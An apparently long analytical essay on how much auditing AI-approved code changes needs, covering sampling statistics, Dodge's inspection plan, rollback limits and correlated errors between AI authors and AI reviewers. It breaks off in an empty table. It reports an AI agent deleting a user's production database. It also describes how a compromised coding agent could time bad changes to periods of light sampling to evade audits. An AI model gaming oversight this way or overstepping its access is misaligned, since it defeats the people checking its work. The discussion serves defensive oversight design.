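A software company can create the same blind spot if it raises its approval threshold and cuts back its checks in the same month. Incidents that take time to surface won't yet appear in the record, and fewer people will be looking for the faults behind them. The company would do better to keep checking approved changes as closely as before, at least until it has compared the newly admitted changes with those that already qualified.

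## How many approved changes must be audited to notice a decline?

The rarer bad changes are, the more approved changes a company must audit to notice a decline in quality, and that number grows quickly.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose auditors check n changes and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all approved changes is bad, each change is fine with probability 1 − p, and all n are fine with probability (1 − p)^n. We can call a clean result surprising if that probability is below 5%. The highest p at which a clean result is not surprising then satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this highest p is about 3/n.

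Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 300 such operations can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 1 in 100. The approximation works for samples larger than about 30.

By the same arithmetic, some of the records that software companies publish are weaker evidence than they seem. Customer.io reported 500 AI-approved pull requests without an incident, which is compatible with an incident rate as high as 1 in 167. If its changes caused incidents at the rate Meta's changes cause outages, about two per thousand, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in 500.

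The table shows what an audit would take, assuming that reading a change properly takes ten minutes.

| Claim about the rate of bad changes | Clean changes needed | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| below 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 hours |
| below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years |

Meta can learn that a change caused an incident without reading the change, so its incident record can cover everything it merges. If none of the 331,720 changes in the RADAR study had caused an incident, that would be barely enough to support a claim that no more than 1 in 100,000 does. But Adams and colleagues report a low but nonzero incident rate for RADAR-reviewed changes, and they don't publish the count. A single incident among the merged changes would raise the 3 in the rule to about 4.7, and Meta would then need about 470,000 changes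 to support the same claim.

The rule also assumes that each change is a separate piece of evidence. A runbook that makes the same edit in 2,000 files gives 2,000 clean changes, but they mostly show that one edit works.

### Noticing that things have got worse

A company that already knows its usual rate of bad changes must instead tell a real decline from bad luck. Suppose 1 in 2,000 approved changes is normally bad, and the company wants a 90% chance of noticing a decline and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

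If the rate of bad changes jumps tenfold, auditing about 1,100 changes is enough to notice. The company would normally expect to find one bad change or none among them, so it can raise the alarm at three. Noticing a doubling takes about 26,000 audited changes. Auditors would normally find 13 bad changes among those, and 26 after the doubling, so the company has to raise the alarm at around 20. At 500 audits a day, collecting enough data would take about two days for the tenfold jump and more than seven weeks for the doubling.

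Auditors can notice a decline sooner if they also count something more common than outages, such as changes they would have sent back for repair. If that is normally 1 in 50 changes, they can notice a doubling in about 650 audits. But a rise in untidy code may have little to do with a rise in dangerous code.

### Auditors who miss things

The calculation so far assumes that auditors spot every bad change they read. If they spot only a share s of them, the chance that they find something wrong with any one change is s × p. A clean sample then shows only that s × p is below 3/n, so p could be as high as 3/(s × n). The sample must be 1/s times as large to support the same claim.

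Anthropic has a rough measure of s for its automated reviewers. Clinton reports that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. If auditors caught the same share, showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 900,000 clean changes instead of 300,000. Those bugs were probably harder to catch than average, since they had already slipped past whatever review Anthropic had at the time, but bugs that review missed are the ones an audit needs to find.

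Meta's case is more worrying because its experts apparently concluded that human reviewers would have caught none of RADAR's incidents. If they were right, s is close to zero for the changes that matter most, and rereading would find almost none of them, however many changes were audited. Auditors should therefore also check the error logs, complaints and later repairs that accumulate in the days or weeks after a change is merged, which the original reviewers could not have seen.

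A company can estimate s by planting known bad changes in the sample, as Anthropic does to test new AI reviewers. If auditors find 30 of 50 planted changes, the estimate is 60%, but the true figure could easily be from 45% to 74%, so planning with 45% would be prudent. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones.

An AI auditor could read every approved change, which would remove the limit on sample size but not the uncertainty about s. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described a similar problem in software testing. Looking back over two decades, they observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt had moved to the test oracle, the part of the test that decides whether each result is correct.

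### Dodge's plan

A fixed sample is wasteful when all is well and too small when it isn't. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a plan in 1943 that adjusts the amount of checking to the results. He designed it for factory production lines. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the two steps:

1. Check every item until i in a row are good.
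2. Then check only a fraction f, chosen without bias. At the first bad item, go back to step 1.

The average share of items checked follows from the length of each step. In step 2, inspectors check 1/p items on average before they find a bad one, while 1/(fp) items go past. Step 1 takes (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) checks on average. Dividing the checks in a full cycle by the items in a full cycle gives

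F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

Here is the plan applied to a queue of 25,000 changes a day, about RADAR's peak. Auditors check every change until 500 in a row are clean, then check 1 in 50. For the last column, we assume that auditors spot every bad change they read and that engineers fix it.

| True rate of bad changes | Average share checked | Checks a day | Bad changes a day | Bad changes that get through |
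| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.6% | 640 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 1 in 500 | 5.3% | 1,300 | 50 | 47 |
| 1 in 200 | 20% | 5,000 | 125 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 76% | 18,900 | 250 | 61 |

When few changes are bad, the plan requires little more review than a fixed 2% sample. As the rate of bad changes rises, step 1 takes longer, from about 570 changes at 1 in 2,000 to about 15,000 at 1 in 100. Fewer bad changes get through at 1 in 100 than at 1 in 200, because people review most changes at the higher rate. Whatever the rate, an average of at most about 106 bad changes a day get through in the long run. For code, step 1 would mean restoring human review before merging, while the sampling in step 2 could happen afterwards.

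Few companies have enough people free to read 18,900 changes a day. The queue would grow, and managers would be tempted to suspend the plan just when it was working. The plan would be easier to keep if each source of changes had its own, so that only the changes from a bad runbook would go back to full review.

The plan also takes time to reveal a decline. If the rate of bad changes jumps to 1 in 100 during step 2, the chance that a given change is both bad and sampled is 1 in 5,000. By the rule of three, 15,000 changes must go through before auditors have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. That takes about 14 hours, during which about 150 bad changes merge.

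Auditors who miss half the bad changes do more damage under this plan than in a simple sample, because their misses also return the plan to light checking too soon. When 1 in 100 changes is bad, these misses cut the share of changes checked from 76% to 20% and raise the number of bad changes that get through from 61 a day to 225.

Hryniewicz considers the switching rule the plan's weakest point, because a single bad item brings back full checking. In the example, that would happen about every four days even at the good rate of 1 in 2,000. Dodge and his colleague Torrey published two less strict versions in 1951. In one, inspectors return to full checking only if they find a second bad item soon after the first. The other adds a check of the four items after the first bad one, in case quality has suddenly collapsed. That precaution would suit code, because a faulty agent can produce many bad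 changes in a row.

Dodge's guarantee depends on bad items arriving at a steady rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the share of bad items that get through without that assumption, but the limit is higher. Hryniewicz describes the worst case as an "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. In the code example, the demon would submit only good changes during full checking and only bad ones during sampling. On average, 49 bad changes would get through before auditors found the fiftieth, and 500 good ones would follow while they checked everything. Bad changes would therefore make up 49 of every 550, or 8.9%, which is about 21 times Dodge's limit. An attacker who had taken over a coding agent could try the same thing, so a company should hide from its agents whether full checking or sampling is in force.

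### Rules for changing the level of inspection

Buyers of manufactured goods have long used written rules to decide when to inspect more or less. In a well-known version, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), inspectors sample each batch and reject it if they find too many defects. Tightened inspection makes it harder for a batch to pass, and reduced inspection uses smaller samples.

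| Current level | New level | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | tightened | two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | normal | five batches in a row pass |
| Normal | reduced | ten batches in a row pass with few defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection is desirable |
| Reduced | normal | one batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened | stop accepting | the number of failed batches reaches five |

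After a stop, inspectors resume only once the supplier has taken corrective action, and they resume at the tightened level. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows nearly the same scheme in the international standard. A later American standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires the supplier to correct the cause of the defects before tightened inspection can end, so a lucky run of good batches isn't enough.

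A software company could treat each day's approved changes from one source as a batch. "Stop accepting" would mean sending every change from that source to a human. A surge of changes or a new model would count as irregular production and end reduced inspection, even if the auditors had found nothing wrong. The Department of Defense also requires inspectors to apply the rules separately to each class of defect, so a good record on slow pages wouldn't offset a bad one on security holes.

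These rules are fixed in advance, like the NRC's colour ratings for nuclear plants. Two failures are enough to tighten inspection, but it takes at least ten passes to qualify for the reduced level. However, the 1989 tables cover only defect rates of 1 in 10,000 or more, and the Department of Defense describes them as unsuitable where suppliers can reach a few defects per million.

### Why to look hardest near the threshold

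Changes just below the approval threshold are more informative to audit than others. They have the highest predicted risk of any that skip human review, so auditors should find more bad ones among them. They are also the newest to automated approval and have the shortest record. If the company is considering raising the threshold again, they are its best guide to the changes it would approve automatically next.

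Risk seems to be concentrated at the top of Meta's ranking. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. RADAR normally sends the riskiest changes to humans, but risk is probably concentrated in a similar way among the changes it approves.

The next table compares two ways to allocate 5,000 audits among changes below the 50th percentile. The rates are invented, but their average of 1 in 2,000 matches Meta's past outage rate for the safer half. Each band contains the same number of changes.

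| Risk percentile | Bad changes per 10,000 | Uniform sample | Expected finds | Weighted sample | Expected finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 250 | 0.03 |
| 10–20 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 250 | 0.05 |
| 20–30 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 500 | 0.15 |
| 30–40 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 40–50 | 13 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 3,000 | 3.9 |
| Total | 5 on average | 5,000 | 2.5 | 5,000 | 4.7 |

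With the same amount of reading, auditors should find nearly twice as many bad changes in the weighted sample as in the uniform one. The chance that they find none is about 1% with the weighted sample, compared with 8% with the uniform sample.

Auditors have to correct for the weighting when they estimate the overall rate. Finding 4.7 bad changes in 5,000 suggests a rate of about 1 in 1,060, twice the true figure, because the sample overrepresents risky changes. To correct for this, auditors can calculate the rate in each band separately and then average those rates.

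Weighting also relies on the risk score, which the audit should be testing. If the model stopped detecting some danger and the band it rates safest became as bad as the riskiest one, the uniform sample would have a 73% chance of finding at least one bad change in that band, compared with 28% for the weighted sample. A company that weights its sample toward riskier changes, as Anthropic does, should therefore choose part of it uniformly at random.

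### What testing can't show

Some failures are so serious that even 1 in 100,000 would be too many. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the requirement that critical systems on airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. On its model, an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing. That chance is one half when t equals t₀, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

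Better statistics can't make up for the shortage of evidence. An observer can start with a strong belief that the program is reliable, but most of the final confidence then comes from that belief rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development method could justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is only (n + 1)/(n + 2).

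If a company has raised its approval threshold four times without trouble, that formula puts the chance of a trouble-free fifth increase at five in six, which may be lower than the company expects. Even that estimate is too high, because the formula treats every increase as equally risky, whereas each one normally admits riskier changes than the last.

Most code changes don't need anything like an airliner's reliability, because a website can survive an outage. Outages are also common enough to measure. Rare disasters, such as a change that permanently deletes users' data, are harder to measure. To show that fewer than 1 in 10 million changes do this, a company merging 25,000 a day would need more than three years without a case. For failures this rare, Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on the software being that reliable. British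 nuclear guidelines of the time took this approach by not allowing anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### When the model changes

Over three years, a company would also replace its AI reviewer several times. A new version may well be better, but the record comes from the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much an assessor can rely on the old version's record when judging the new one, with examples such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system.

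In one of their cases, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Those beliefs don't rule out a new system that fails every time, so the highest average failure rate consistent with them is about 11%. Ten tests without a failure lower that figure to 0.5%, and 1,000 lower it to just over 0.1%. More tests can't bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed a lower rate for the old system.

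Treating the old record as a cautious estimate for the new version is also a mistake, even if everyone is certain the new version is better. An improvement might have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one. A few tests would soon expose a terrible system, but a mediocre one can pass many, so the same clean tests justify less trust in the new system than they would have in the old one.

For code approval, this supports putting every upgraded reviewer back into shadow mode, or at least back to step 1 of Dodge's plan. The remaining doubt has a practical basis, because Clinton's incident agent behaved differently after a model upgrade. The company can restore automated approval in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a similar method for self-driving cars in which developers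 limit the risk at first and allow more driving as safe operation accumulates.

The record can also go stale when the model that writes the code changes, even if the reviewer stays the same, because the reviewer then encounters new kinds of mistakes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) analyses the equivalent problem for a self-driving car that moves to new driving conditions. In its example, the car has completed 200 scenarios in the new conditions without failing. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence in the car's safety only from 84% to 90%, and further old evidence adds almost nothing. A company should therefore restart its count of clean changes when it upgrades either its coding agents or its reviewers.

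## Does being able to undo a change justify a looser threshold?

The best argument for approving code more freely than aircraft parts is that engineers can often withdraw a bad code change within minutes. Faulty steam generators permanently closed the San Onofre nuclear plant, and the 737 MAX fleet was grounded for 20 months. If a broken photo-upload page works again 15 minutes after it fails, the mistaken approval does little harm, and a company can tolerate more such mistakes. If human reviewers would have caught none of RADAR's incidents, as Meta's experts apparently concluded, quick rollback protects Meta's users from such faults better than another reviewer would. Less review also speeds up some repairs, because fixes need approval too.

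A software change can be hard to reverse, as with the software fault that grounded the 737 MAX. Engineers have to notice the fault while they can still reach the affected machines, and even then they may not be able to repair the harm already done.

### Undoing a change and tightening the gate

Rolling back a change removes one fault. Lowering the approval threshold keeps similar changes from merging unread, but it does not remove those already merged. Suppose a company raises its threshold, merges 5,000 extra changes a day without human review, and lowers the threshold again after 30 days. If one in 2,000 of those changes is bad, engineers still have to find about 75 bad changes in the code.

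Returning to a stricter threshold may take a single edit to a settings file, but people then have to review the changes that are no longer approved automatically. At ten minutes each, 5,000 changes a day would require more than 100 full-time reviewers. The FAA could take back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing because it had inspectors to do it. A company that has moved its reviewers to other work can't tighten its threshold as easily.

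Fast repairs can also hide the need to tighten the threshold. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may fix a fault without anyone recording a production incident. If they fix it with a further edit instead of a revert, the revert rate doesn't rise either. A runbook could then keep its clean 60-day record because engineers fixed its faults quickly. A company should therefore count every repair, even a quick one, towards the trigger for tightening its threshold.

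### What faster rollback is worth

The expected harm from bad changes depends on how many there are and what each one costs:

expected harm = N × (h × T + L)

Here N is the number of bad changes, h is the harm each does per hour, and L is the harm that rollback can't repair. T is the number of hours from when the change reaches users until rollback, including the time engineers take to notice the problem.

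In one invented example, a change breaks a shopping page. Customers come back to buy once it works again, so the only harm is extra work for the support staff. In a second invented example, a change writes the password to a customer database into a log that outsiders can read. Undoing that change keeps the password out of future logs, but anyone who has copied it can use it until engineers replace it, and replacing it doesn't recover data already stolen. The table shows what happens if a higher threshold doubles the number of bad changes while better tools halve the time until rollback.

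| | Broken page | Leaked password |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm per hour until rollback | $2,000 | $100 |
| Harm that rollback can't repair | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total for 10 bad changes, each undone after an hour | $20,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Total for 20 bad changes, each undone after half an hour | $20,000 | $2,001,000 |

Faster rollback fully offsets the harm from the extra broken pages but almost none of the harm from the extra leaks. In general, when the number of bad changes doubles, even instant rollback can't offset the added harm if L is greater than the old h × T. For the broken page, the old h × T is $2,000, so the argument for loosening would fail if each breakage permanently lost the company more than $2,000 in sales.

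A few irreversible faults can also account for most of the total harm. If one bad change in 50 leaks a password and the rest break pages for an hour, the leak does slightly more harm than the other 49 combined. A company that judges its threshold by the typical incident would overlook these faults.

The typical rollback time is misleading for the same reason. Suppose engineers undo 19 bad changes in ten minutes each and take a day to undo the twentieth. The median is ten minutes, but the slow case accounts for 88% of the time users spend with a fault. Adams and colleagues don't publish detection or recovery times for RADAR, so we can't tell from their results how much rollback reduces its risk.

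### What each safeguard can detect

Staged release mainly reduces h. If a new version goes to 1% of users first, a fault does roughly 1% of its full harm per hour. Engineers watch for trouble for a set period, sometimes called bake-in time, before releasing the version to a larger group. This works well for faults that cause frequent, obvious errors, but less well for rare ones. If a fault affects one visitor in 10,000 and the first group contains 5,000 visitors, there is only a 39% chance that any of them will encounter it, and a single error may not stand out from the usual ones.

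Automatic rollback reduces T. Monitoring software tracks measurements such as error rates and response times, and restores the previous version if they cross preset limits. It can't react to harm that nobody measures. For example, a page that loads quickly and without errors may still show customers the wrong price.

It can also be hard to tell which change to undo. Adams and colleagues warn that when several changes land close together, engineers may blame the wrong one for an incident. On its busiest days, RADAR reviews about 17 changes a minute. Engineers can restore an earlier version of the whole service without identifying the faulty change, but this also removes the harmless changes released since then, including any security fixes.

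A delay before merging, like RADAR's, can reduce N if someone uses it to reject a bad change. The change isn't running yet, so there are no user errors to observe, but a person or tool might detect something new, such as a sudden burst of similar changes from one runbook.

None of these safeguards does much about L, except that staged release exposes fewer people to the harm.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

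CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), the faulty file dates from 04:09 UTC and the corrected one from 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed, an average of over 100,000 for every minute the file was available.

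Machines that came online after 05:27 were safe. But many of those that had already crashed couldn't stay online long enough to receive the corrected file, so people had to repair them individually. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows software was back online on 29 July, ten days after the crash. Measuring only the time until rollback, which was 78 minutes, would have left out this recovery period.

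The fault was that the update could specify 21 pieces of information to check, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier updates had set the 21st to accept anything, so the software never tried to read it. CrowdStrike's tests did the same, and its validation program was written on the wrong assumption that all 21 would be there. The July update was the first to look for a specific value for the 21st, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read it.

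Several earlier updates of the same type had worked, but they were poor evidence about this one because none of them had used the faulty part. An AI agent's clean record can mislead in the same way if its next change is the first to run some neglected piece of code.

CrowdStrike hadn't released this kind of update in stages. Staged release would very probably have limited the damage, since the crashes were obvious and came soon after the file arrived. The company now starts with a small trial and then releases to successively larger groups, waiting between stages to watch for problems. Delaying security updates gives attackers more time, but an hour's trial would have done far less harm than this failure did.

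### When a fault outlives the undo button

Staged release wouldn't have caught the fault behind the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. In July, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that connect users to its email service. The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. But it could freeze a server under heavy load. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker ones.

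Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists the conditions that exposed the fault on 12 November: fewer servers than usual, extra traffic from Teams, and the North American peak. The service could normally have handled all three together. As servers froze, their traffic moved to the remaining servers and froze those too. Within two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding.

Microsoft's normal rollback tools couldn't quickly remove a change that was months old, so its engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), they began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the trouble started. Waiting traffic then overloaded servers as they came back online, which slowed recovery further. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* says the disruption ended at 16:10 UTC, almost 24 hours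 after it began.

Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, as Woodruff (2026) notes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*. The outage is still useful evidence about rollback, which works best while a change is new. If a company merges more changes without reading them, it will probably accumulate more dormant faults, and each will become harder to remove as engineers build on it.

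Email failures can also do lasting harm elsewhere. Microsoft lost no messages, according to Office Watch. But Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reports that chlorine injured 15 guests at a German theme park hotel after the outage blocked alerts. Microsoft's engineers could hardly have predicted the injuries by reading the July update, and restoring the servers didn't undo them.

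### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times linked a series of failures at Amazon's online shop to AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account of four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. An internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents.

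The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* also repeats a Financial Times claim that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. If true, this would be a clear case of a company tightening its approval rules after problems, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that no such requirement existed.

Amazon also denies that AI-written code caused any of the incidents. It says that only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems then let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Roytburg reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the shop. That could mean something less strict than a sign-off rule.

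There is better evidence for a smaller step, which is to restrict what people and their tools can reach. Amazon says it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after a separate interruption at its cloud business. It blames that interruption on misconfigured access controls, a problem it says could happen with any developer tool. The new restriction doesn't show that Amazon had approved AI-written code too freely.

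### Changes that rollback doesn't cover

A company can use reversibility as a reason to raise the threshold for some changes without raising it for all of them. It should exclude at least these:

| Type of change | What remains after rollback |
| --- | --- |
| Opens a security hole that nobody finds for months | data that attackers have already copied |
| Exposes a password or other secret | copies of the secret, until engineers replace it |
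| Deletes or overwrites stored data | the missing data, unless there is a usable backup |
| Sends or repeats payments | wrong charges that staff must find and refund |
| Goes to devices the company doesn't control | devices that can't receive the correction |
| Alters review, testing or monitoring tools | other bad changes that got through in the meantime |

Some of these changes look harmless. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that makes a program retry a failed payment request. If the first payment went through but the confirmation got lost, the customer may pay twice. Programmers prevent this by attaching an identifier that lets the payment system recognise a repeated request. A reviewer has to notice that the identifier is missing, because a short trial may not include a lost confirmation.

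Deleted data is sometimes recoverable. Hall describes how an agent made by Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, deleted data from a user's application database in 2025. The data was restored, and Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones by default. But restoring data is a separate operation from restoring code, and a backup may lack whatever users entered after it was made. Hall recommends requiring separate authorisation and rehearsing the recovery before any release that alters stored data.

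The company should define these exclusions by what a change can affect, such as the payment system or the live database. It should not rely on a model alone to decide them, because even Vercel's cautious model labels some security changes low-risk.

Changes to the review and monitoring tools need the strictest rule because they affect every term in the harm formula. Loosening the automated reviewer's instructions lets more bad changes merge, and disabling an alarm delays their reversal, even if neither change causes an error itself. Automatic rollback won't reverse a change that has switched off the measurement rollback relies on, so changes to these tools should require human approval however low they score.

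## Can an AI reviewer be an independent check on AI-written code?

Requiring human approval for the most dangerous changes helps only if the human notices the danger. Before Vercel automated any approvals, people approved over half of the pull requests in its largest repository without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, because a good change needs no comment. But only one change caused an incident during Vercel's experiment, and a person had reviewed and approved it after the model labelled it high-risk.

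Even people who read the code may not fully understand it. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

People may review better when they have less to review. After Vercel stopped requiring review of low-risk changes, its reviewers went from reviewing 13 pull requests a week to just over five. They also raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6.3%. But reviewers may have known where to look because the model now posts a warning on those pull requests. They rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk pull requests both before and after the change.

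Clinton reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with AI review, and that the company gained confidence in the findings by making the agents prove each one. These figures measure how often reviewers comment, but a reviewer that comments on half of all changes can still miss the worst faults.

### People and software spotting dangerous commands

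Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before running it, or leave the decision to an automatic classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test comparing the two. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

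The test covered commands, not code review. Code reviewers read longer text with more context and usually know the project, while these testers had no codebase of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Even so, the decline over a session should concern any company whose reviewers approve dozens of changes a day.

### When author and reviewer share a blind spot

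An AI reviewer helps most when it catches faults the author missed. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. An AI author and an AI reviewer could fail this way if both learned the same wrong idea from the same training data.

Suppose agents submit 10,000 changes and 2% of them, or 200, are bad. A reviewer that misses 10% of bad changes lets 20 through. If the reviewer instead shares the author's blind spots and misses 60%, it lets 120 through, six times as many. This would happen if the reviewer couldn't detect the mistakes in about 111 of the bad changes, just over half, and missed 10% of the other 89.

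The difference grows if the company adds more copies of the same reviewer:

| Reviews of each change | Bad changes that get through, if reviewers miss independently | Bad changes that get through, if they share the author's blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 2 | 112 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 111 |

Adding independent reviewers would soon make bad changes very rare. If the reviewers shared blind spots, they would catch the ordinary mistakes, but running more copies would not catch the rest. A company that tested its reviewer only on faults from other authors could measure a 10% miss rate and expect the results in the middle column.

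Anthropic's test of dangerous commands gives a real example of overlap, though between people and a classifier. People caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but about 15% of those it caught, probably because some commands looked harmless to both. A person checking what the classifier let through would therefore have caught a much smaller share of dangerous commands than the overall human rate of 13.6% suggests.

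### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Aviation engineers once hoped to get independent checks by having separate teams each write their own version of the same program. The aircraft would run all the versions and compare their answers, so one team's mistake would show up as a disagreement. The Airbus A310 used two programs this way to control its slats and flaps.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

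Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to joint failures on only about 127 tests, a tenth as many.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Students at both universities made the same mistakes without copying from each other, because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong.

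The experiment used one small problem, and most of its programmers had little professional experience. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. They had originally drawn the modest conclusion that separate versions can still improve reliability, but perhaps by less than the independence assumption predicts.

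The experiment also tested authors, not reviewers. A reviewer sees the finished code and may spot a mistake it would have made. But a reviewer with the same misconception, that comparing cosines was safe, would have approved all four programs. Formal independence requirements can separate the reviewer's job from the author's, but they can't remove a misconception the two share.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when software must be extremely reliable. Code review is easier to study, because bad changes are common enough for a company to count how many get past both author and reviewer.

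### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time.

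Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. The same was true of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so using a reviewer from a different company may add less independence as models improve. When models graded each other, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

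The 60% figure doesn't transfer to code, because programming offers far more ways to be wrong than a multiple-choice question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but this is weaker evidence because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

### AI reviewers on AI-written code

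Tests on code give a more mixed picture. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and how much effort it used. The strongest model, Opus, did best, and rejected only two of the 35 correct patches.

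The 45% may exaggerate the problem. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may require something that wasn't in the original request, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, which makes an AI code review tool. But the study does resemble automated approval, where the reviewer sees only the faults that earlier checks have missed.

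Repeating a review helped very little, so five matching votes from one model may be little better than one. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort and never changed its verdict. In an example from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a much weaker model accepted the same faulty patch in all five of its reviews.

Opus also seemed to have memorized how Django's developers fixed many of these problems. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews that clearly drew on that memory, compared with 46% in the others. Harder patches might explain some of the gap. But a reviewer that has memorized the right fix may also read it into a wrong patch, much as authors overlook their own errors when proofreading.

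*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read the code but not run it, and had to return a final version.

| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by Codex GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
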